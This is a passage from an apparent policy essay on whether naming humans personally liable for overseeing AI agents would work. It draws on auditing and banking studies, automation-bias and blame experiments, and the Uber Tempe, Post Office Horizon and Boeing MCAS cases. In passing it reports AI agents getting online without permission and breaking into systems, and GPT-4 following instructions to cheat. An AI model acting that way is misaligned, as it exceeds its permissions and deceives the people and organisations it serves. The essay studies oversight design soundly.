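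American partners also had less room to improve, because they already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision than British partners. Lennox and Li reproduce an insurance underwriter's index of litigation risk, which gives the United States a score of 15 and the United Kingdom 10. Naming American partners on a form probably changed their chance of punishment very little.

The choice of comparison also matters. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the first year of the American rule. Cunningham and colleagues criticise an earlier version of that work for relying on year-to-year changes, which can make a general trend look like an effect of the rule. Carcello and Li used foreign companies as a comparison, but the British rule first applied to financial years beginning in April 2008,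 so its introduction overlapped with the financial crisis, which did not affect every country equally.

Evidence from the Netherlands casts doubt on whether a signature alone improves audit quality. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied a rule requiring Dutch audit partners, who had no tradition of signing, to sign their reports. Using British companies as a comparison, they found no substantial change in quality, and their statistical checks suggested that they would have detected a large one.

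Naming someone therefore seems to have a modest effect at best if their duties and potential penalties stay the same. A law that only required developers to list an overseer for each AI agent would be closest to the American form, and would probably achieve little.

Naming can also make people defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) examined "going concern" warnings, in which auditors express serious doubt that a company can stay in business. Auditors issued more of them after the American rule, but more of the warnings turned out to be false alarms. An overseer with her name on a register might pause more harmless runs. The extra pauses could still be worthwhile, since a needless pause may do much less harm than a break-in, but they wouldn't mean that her judgement had improved.

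The higher fees are ambiguous for the same reason. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes Carcello and Li as expecting accountable partners to have their teams do more work. Accounting firms had warned the American regulator that much of the extra work would be unnecessary and would serve to protect the partner. The higher fees could therefore reflect either necessary or unnecessary work.

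### What senior managers say about their own regime

Evaluations of Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a financial firm, rely mainly on asking people whether it works. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers surveyed said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, as did about 95% of firms. Mondaq reported that the trade body UK Finance questioned 60 senior managers at 25 banking institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk.

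Such figures are weak evidence of what people did. The PRA chose a balanced sample of 140 firms, but those firms were telling their own regulator about a regime that it enforces. Few executives would tell it that personal accountability had not made them more careful. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, says 120 firms were surveyed, less than a tenth of those the PRA regulates. The small share matters less than the incentive to give a favourable answer, which a larger survey would not remove.

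The evaluation also found that firms were cutting executives' pay after things went wrong, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent, because it had introduced new pay rules as well. Firms rarely reported their senior managers for misconduct. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* counts 16 notifications in about four and a half years, when regulators had approved people for some 7,850 senior roles. This could mean that senior managers behaved very well or that their firms were reluctant to report them.

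The legal scholar Eleanore Hickman has become somewhat more positive about the regime. In *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) judged it sound in principle but disappointing in practice. Hickman (2024) wrote that it had given senior managers a greater sense of responsibility, though people were still debating its enforcement and its effects on culture and on keeping talented staff.

Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable and that this encouraged more diligent, deliberate thinking. The researchers also spoke to the executives' subordinates, who are better placed than a regulator to notice whether their boss has started asking harder questions. However,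 the study relies on what people said and has no comparable group of executives outside the regime.

When Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* described this research, the Australian regulator had not yet brought any enforcement action under the regime. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), which Hickman co-wrote, concludes that weak enforcement in Britain matters little except for the signal it sends. This fits poorly with the economic models, in which a penalty that is never imposed should not deter anyone. Executives may overestimate their risk, or worry more about their board and reputation than about a fine. The effect may not last, however, as the PRA found that managers' early nervousness had faded as they got used to the regime.

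### Insurance and departures

Chief information security officers, who run companies' defences against hackers, are probably the professionals whose position is most like that of people overseeing AI agents. American authorities have brought personal cases against a few of them, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief over the concealment of a data breach. Surveys of security chiefs since then have mostly recorded worries and intentions, such as whether they would refuse a job without liability insurance. Respondents who want insurance have a good reason to say they would refuse, even if they would take the job. Resignations, unfilled posts and the terms of new contracts would be much better evidence of how security chiefs have responded.

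The finance industry's warnings have the same weakness. *Held to account*, by the investment managers' trade body AIMA, predicts a "brain drain" from the top of financial firms if scrutiny keeps growing. It describes a fear that could deter candidates, not a count of people who left. The PRA heard a subtler concern, that firms might propose candidates who resemble the previous manager because the regulator had already approved someone similar.

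Companies have cited such fears to explain their decisions. Eldar quotes Warrantech, which told shareholders before its move from Delaware to Nevada that qualified directors "otherwise might be unwilling to serve because of the risks involved". The company did move, but this explanation came from a board that stood to gain from the protection from liability.

Share prices provide evidence that is less affected by self-interest. In *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market*, Donelson, Tori and Yust studied a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that unexpectedly made it easier to sue directors over their own pay. Companies and directors both reacted, and Delaware companies' shares fell significantly in the short term. Investors evidently thought that greater liability for directors would cost companies money. But the ruling covered only directors' pay, so it is weak evidence of how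 many people would refuse a job supervising a dangerous system.

Insurance can also become scarce when people want it most. Lennox and Li report that open claims against Britain's six largest audit firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. Past claims became a poor guide to future ones, so insurers could not estimate the risk and offered less cover. Insurers of AI overseers would have even less claims history to work from. If they refused cover or charged very high premiums, developers might struggle to recruit even people who intended to be careful.

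### Risks that people can see and learn from

The bankers and auditors in these studies could usually see the risk they were accountable for and act on it. A banker could turn down a borrower, and an audit partner could demand more evidence or refuse to approve the accounts. They also had regular chances to discover and correct misjudgments, because borrowers repaid or defaulted and partners had new accounts to check every year.

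An overseer of AI agents may get almost no feedback about severe harm. In the economic example, the overseer's care reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, she has an 82% chance of seeing no disaster if she is careless and a 90% chance if she is careful. She could hardly tell from her own experience whether her precautions worked, and a careless overseer could easily conclude that she was good at her job.

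Researchers would have the same difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need to follow about 2,300 overseers in each group for a year. The agents' abilities would also have to stay the same during that year, but developers replace their models every few months.

Smaller failures happen more often and could provide the missing feedback. Auditing researchers study accruals and corrected accounts, which they can measure every year, instead of waiting for companies to collapse. For AI agents, the equivalents might be tests that ran without monitoring, attempts to get around a network restriction, and the time taken to answer a severe alert. Several weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents had shown that they could get online without permission, so a record of small failures might have given useful warning.

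The lesson from auditing is that such measures need a proper comparison group. A regulator that wanted companies to name an overseer for each agent could introduce the rule at some companies a year before others and compare how many severe alerts went unanswered in the two groups. It would also have to check that overseers were reading the alerts and not just closing them, since a named overseer has a reason to keep unanswered alerts off her record. The comparison would be most informative if overseers could stop an agent themselves. Otherwise, a disappointing result might only mean that the overseers had no power to act.

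## Experiments on how overseers behave and whom people blame

Researchers can test on a small scale how personal accountability affects overseers, by telling some participants in an experiment that they will have to justify their performance and comparing them with the rest. No legislature is likely to run the equivalent test by making half of a country's overseers personally liable. In other experiments, researchers ask whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail, which matters to anyone who might have to defend herself in front of a jury.

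### Does accountability make people check the machine?

People often stop looking for problems when a machine is monitoring for them. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a symbol towards a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. For six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong, but they followed the aid about two thirds of the time.

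Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar result in medicine. Forty clinicians who examined knee scans improved from 87% to 96% accuracy with an AI's help, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Removing such aids would therefore make little sense, and the practical problem is getting people to check their output.

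Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less prone to the bias, but making students answer for something narrower, such as their speed, did not have this effect. The students apparently put their effort into whatever they expected to be asked about.

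An AI developer could easily hold its staff accountable for the wrong thing. For example, if OpenAI judged the people who respond to its severe alerts mainly by how quickly they closed them, those responders would have a reason to decide quickly even when unsure.

Professional pilots reacted differently from students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Extra accountability may also add little for people who are already responsible for their passengers' lives, much as naming American audit partners seems to have changed little.

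Accountability may help most when the automated aid is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but there was no such difference among students who were held accountable.

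Reminding people that they are responsible may do nothing. BrainFacts also describes a hiring experiment in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them separate ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did. A job description that makes an overseer "responsible" for an agent is much like that reminder, so a company might gain more by improving what the overseer sees on screen.

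Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people supervise current AI agents and only some of the supervisors face liability. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with any kind of automation. The existing experiments also used very mild consequences, such as the embarrassment a student risks when she has to explain why she missed a gauge. The threat of a criminal charge might make an overseer check more carefully, or it might make her stop every agent that does something unusual.

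### Vague instructions and obedient machines

The person who sets an agent's goal faces a different temptation, to ask for a result without asking how the agent will get it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-rolling game. Over ten rolls, participants earned one cent for each reported one, two cents for each two, and so on. Always reporting a six would earn 60 cents, about 25 cents more than an honest player could expect. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

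| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved in much the same way. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. Someone who turns the dial only partway towards profit may not think of it as lying.

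An executive could benefit from the same ambiguity in court, because a vague but lawful instruction is poor evidence of intent. The participants took advantage of vague instructions even though nobody threatened to punish them for explicit ones. A law that punishes only intent could make vague instructions even more attractive, though the experiment did not test this.

In later experiments, people obeyed instructions to cheat less often than GPT-4 did. Participants wrote the instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. In the die game, they asked people and models to cheat about equally often. When told to cheat as much as possible, people obeyed 42% of the time, although refusing cost them money, while GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. In a second game, where participants could under-report income subject to a tax for the Red Cross, people obeyed 26% of such instructions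 and GPT-4 obeyed 61%.

GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now several generations old, and current ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues also found that adding an explicit ban on cheating to each user's instructions reduced it more than general reminders about honesty did. But a manager who replaces staff with obedient agents loses people who might have objected or later testified against him. This is a good reason to hold the person who sets the goal responsible, as well as the person who watches the agent. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, so the written instructions could help prove the case.

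### Drivers and their automated cars

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. In most of the stories, the car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

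When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, the human's blame score was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first study, which had 786 participants. A machine that was the main driver scored 57 if its backup was human but 68 if its backup was another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases. Having a human in the car seems to take some of the blame off the manufacturer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

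The effect was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 in a version that looked like newspaper articles, and less than 3 in a nationally representative survey of 2,000 Americans. That survey is probably the best guide to how a jury pool would respond, and a difference that small would not change many verdicts.

In that research, the human driver could have avoided the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) looked at drivers who had much less chance of doing so. Its 250 participants each read about a car that had been driving itself for a long time and then suddenly signalled its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and crashed. In one version she had been paying attention. In the others she had been using the car's screen or letting her mind wander, for a shorter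 or longer time.

Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive ones. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. Participants blamed the car and its manufacturer over 50 points less than the driver, and did not assign them more of the blame when the driver was less able to act.

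Most participants who explained their ratings said that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail. That reasoning is fair to a driver who chose to read the news on the car's screen but harsh on one whose mind wandered, because research on supervising automation shows that almost everyone's mind wanders, including trained pilots'. Participants might have changed their minds if an expert witness had explained that research. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them about it, and more than half of the people they recruited had never driven a partially automated vehicle.

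An overseer of AI agents who missed one real alert among 2,000 false ones could expect similar treatment. She accepted the job and had a way to stop the agents but did not use it. To defend herself, she would have to persuade a jury that nobody could have read all the alerts, but participants in the driving study gave little weight to such arguments even when they accepted them as true.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

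Medical experiments more closely resemble a trial because they ask people to decide a malpractice case. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led a study in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants thought the radiologist more culpable if an AI had detected the abnormality. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that a radiologist who agreed with a mistaken AI was not judged significantly more leniently than one who had used no AI. Participants were more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

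A follow-up experiment tested whether a different procedure would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had examined the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had examined it first without the AI and then again with it. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions.

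The jurors gave the radiologist credit for the second reading even though it caught nothing in this case, though a second reading may well catch some mistakes in others. An overseer of AI agents might likewise protect herself by adding a visible second check that finds very little, which is the kind of defensive effort the economic models predict.

Doctors also have to decide whether to accept an AI's treatment advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose decision to accept or reject such advice had led to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the scenario, a cancer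 patient gets worse because of the chemotherapy dose her doctor chose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
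| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected a standard recommendation, going against both the AI and ordinary practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, ratings differed little between doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it. The test could only rule out a medium or large difference, so there may still be a small one. The average rating was above the midpoint in every case, even though the patient had come to harm. On this evidence, people are not especially eager to condemn a professional who used an AI.

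These results still give a doctor a reason to agree with an AI that she thinks is wrong, but it is difficult to show that doctors do this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system that had introduced an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less willing to question it. They may also have feared a lawsuit, but the data can't separate this reason from the other two.

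Experts can also trust a machine too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's findings on chest X-rays, though nothing suggests that they feared liability. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers who must justify their figures to outsiders may choose between human and algorithmic advice according to what those outsiders will value. Personal liability could therefore make an overseer rely more or less on the machine, depending on whether she thinks a court would respect its judgement or her own.

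### Why delegating can also reduce blame

People who hand a harmful decision to somebody else often escape punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the players who lost out mostly punished the second player rather than the first. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

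This seems to conflict with the driving studies, in which people blame the human more than the machine. The conflict is partly explained by what each study compares. The driving studies compare a human with a machine in the same accident, while Feier and colleagues compare a human who used a machine with a human who used another person. A manager could therefore be blamed more than her AI agent but less than a manager whose human assistant had done the same thing.

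The order of events doesn't explain much about whom people blamed in the stories by Awad and colleagues. When both drivers made mistakes, the second driver, who had the last chance to prevent the harm, scored about 7 points lower than the main driver in one study, and the two were within 2 points of each other in the other four. If people simply blamed whoever had the last chance, the second driver should have scored higher than the main driver.

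Control matters more, but people seem to look at whether someone formally had it. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people blamed the car or its manufacturer when the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or override button. In their own experiment, the driver could take over in principle, and participants blamed her even when they doubted that she could do so in time. Giving an overseer a stop button may therefore expose her to more blame, even if she has no realistic chance of using it in time.

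The person's role may explain the rest. The drivers in these studies were assigned to watch the road and step in, and they visibly failed to do so just before the crash. A player who delegates a decision has no further task to fail at. If people mainly blame whoever fails at an assigned task, they will blame an overseer more than the person who set up the system months earlier. No experiment seems to have varied role, control and the type of delegate together, so this is only a plausible reading of separate results.

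The two tendencies could reinforce each other after an incident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026. A jury might blame the person on monitoring duty and be lenient towards an executive who chose to leave the test unmonitored. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors that scenario and changing one fact at a time, such as whether the monitor had asked for more staff and the executive had refused.

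### Real juries, prosecutors and months of monitoring

Participants in these studies read a short account alone and give a rating within minutes, while jurors hear witnesses for days, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade other jurors. Awad and colleagues accept that such instructions and expert testimony can reduce bias but doubt that they remove it. Jurors also don't have to pass attention checks, whereas Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants for failing them or not finishing the survey.

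Opinions about AI may also have changed since these experiments. Tacconelli's participants answered in 2023 and 2024, before there was much news about agents breaking into companies. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's perceptions of AI, and their effect on human liability, are "evolving quickly along with the technology".

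None of these experiments studied prosecutors, who decide which individuals a criminal jury will judge. A prosecutor considers what she can prove, how much the case will cost and whether a junior employee would be more useful as a witness. If she charges only the person on monitoring duty, the jury will not judge the executive. Vignette studies in which participants rate every possible culprit leave out this step.

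Short tasks are also a poor guide to how people monitor a system over months. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher's article in Tech Policy Press, reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. An overseer who is careful at first because she fears liability may become less careful over time.

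The hospital data from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cover years of real work. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. A court deciding what a reasonable radiologist would do could find reputable radiologists who did either.

A hospital could not identify its careless radiologists by counting how often they overruled the AI. Radiologists who looked at about a quarter of its alerts agreed with the AI on 91% of the clots it flagged. Agreement was only 81% both among those who looked at very few alerts, who may have been ignoring the AI, and among those who looked at almost half, who may have been checking it closely. A regulator who judged overseers of AI agents by how often they stopped an agent would have the same problem.

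Laboratory tasks also contain far more errors than most real jobs. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour. If an overseer's agents take ten bad actions in every 200,000, only about one in 200 sessions of 100 actions would contain one. Researchers have to plant errors much more often than that to have anything to measure, but a participant who sees a failure every few minutes has good reason to stay alert, while an overseer on the job may go more than two months without seeing one.

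## Case histories of people blamed for automated systems

### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, to watch a self-driving car and take over if it failed. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, during her 73rd trip around the same test route. She had been on the road for 39 minutes, and the car had prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022).

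The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies it could not avoid to the safety driver, and it would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

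Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

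The NTSB also criticised Uber at length. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the rest. Cameras filmed Uber's drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

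At least one manager, Robbie Miller, warned executives about safety in an 890-word email days before the fatal Uber crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Wired reports that he urged them to put a second employee back in the cars.

Prosecutors first considered whether Uber was criminally liable. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. This removed the conflict, so the case went back to the first office, which still had to decide whether to charge Vasquez. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide, and she faced four to eight years in prison. She pleaded guilty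 to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. A second employee would have cost Uber roughly $20 to $24 an hour in wages, based on pay reported by Wired. Uber says cost was not the reason it switched to one driver per car, and it told the NTSB that the switch let it run more cars. A month after prosecutors cleared the company, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving division.

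### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it can result from the way a system divides work between people and machines, without anyone planning it.

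Air France Flight 447 is one of her main examples. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. The two junior pilots gave conflicting commands, and neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The plane fell into the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes and mentioned only later, if at all, that Airbus had known about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

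Elish points out that the official standard for autopilots made this outcome likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. After that, anything that goes wrong is the pilot's failure by definition. OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts could have a similar effect. If the monitoring program pages someone and the 30-minute deadline passes, the program has worked correctly and any failure is the person's.

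Vasquez fits this description less well than the pilots do. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time to brake, and she knew that the company banned phones. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for photographing a plane's vapour trail from a test car, told Wired that what she did was far worse than his lapse. A reader can accept everything Elish writes about Air France and still think that Vasquez deserved some punishment.

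The best argument in Vasquez's defence is that people are bad at supervising automated systems. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. In 2013 Google gave its own employees self-driving cars to supervise on their commutes, and ended the test within weeks because they typed on their phones and fell asleep. A commentator argues on his website, Visual Expert, that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis when it named Vasquez as the cause.

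But complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains a television show that was playing before the test drive began. The Google trial shows that some drivers were bound to stop watching. That is a strong reason to blame a company that relied on one unsupervised driver in each car, but it doesn't excuse every driver who stops watching. Vasquez and Uber were probably both at fault, and it was unjust to charge only Vasquez.

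A civil court can divide responsibility between parties. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a death and the driver 67% responsible. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot system and had reached for a dropped phone. A criminal jury trying Vasquez, by contrast, could only have convicted or acquitted her, and Uber's share of the fault would not have reduced her own.

### Branch managers and the Horizon system

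Most of the British Post Office's branch managers, known as sub-postmasters, ran their branches as small businesses. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system made by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon sometimes made it look as though money was missing. Although the managers had done nothing wrong, the Post Office demanded that they cover these shortfalls with their own money, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

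The BBC puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 900, while The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* says that about 1,000 were wrongfully prosecuted. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some lost small sums and others went to prison. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

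Managers had to explain losses that had never occurred. They could see the total shortfall but not the software's error records, which Fujitsu held and which would have shown that the losses weren't real. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Helpline staff often told managers who called that nobody else was having trouble.

English criminal law made the branch managers' position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the courts fell back on an older presumption that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time, which the defendant can rebut (Mason, 2025, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*). In practice a branch manager needed evidence of faults to rebut it,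 and the Post Office and its supplier held that evidence.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about the system. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She was pregnant at the time. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon. A High Court judge later found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute.

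The presumption that a computer was working correctly sensibly prevents a motorist from making prosecutors call a software engineer to prove that an ordinary speed camera worked. But it treats a well-tested device and a sprawling accounting system alike. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether the law should change.

The presumption could be dangerous in a new way when applied to AI agents. Suppose a software fault causes an agent's log to record an overseer's silence as approval of a payment. A prosecutor could present the log as reliable, and the overseer would need the developer's engineers to show otherwise. A customer such as the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class would be in an even weaker position, because he would not have worked for the developer or known whom to ask.

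The managers fit Elish's definition better than Vasquez does, but they do not fit her account of when moral crumple zones form. She expects them to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not tell that it was malfunctioning, the faults came to light slowly, and the manufacturer took the blame. Horizon's faults were also hidden from its users and slow to come to light, yet the Post Office blamed the users for more than a decade. The likely difference is that the Post Office ran the system, investigated the shortfalls and brought most of the prosecutions itself.

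Holding anyone more senior responsible has been much harder. Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors. In a statement, the Post Office's chair acknowledged that "Lots of people made choices over two decades" but did not identify any of them (Post Office, 2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the inquiry could not publish its final report before September 2026, and that police were waiting for it before recommending charges. In June 2026 members of Parliament were still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment towards compensation, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

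### The pilot who dealt with Boeing's regulator

Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, was neither an operator nor a senior executive. He dealt with the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The plane had a new automated system, MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

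Boeing had intended MCAS to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds. Forkner had asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016, after a session in a flight simulator, he messaged a colleague that the system was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he knew about the change from then on and concealed it from the FAA to save Boeing money. They charged him with defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers said that the engineers had never told him about the change, that he had been describing a simulator that wasn't working properly, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation.

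Forkner's acquittal shows only that prosecutors did not prove their case. If he did understand the change to MCAS, his silence mattered, because the FAA might otherwise have required pilots to learn about the system. But he had not designed MCAS or decided that it should rely on one sensor at a time, and he had left Boeing before either crash. After the first crash, people with far more authority than he had held knew what MCAS could do, and the plane kept flying until the second crash.

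Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep training short, including a promise to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the 737 MAX needed simulator training. In a $2.5 billion settlement in 2021, Boeing accepted responsibility for the deception of the FAA, which the Justice Department attributed to two technical pilots. The department said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. It later accused Boeing of breaching the settlement, but in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the department's request. Forkner, one of the two pilots, was the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes.

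### Two security chiefs

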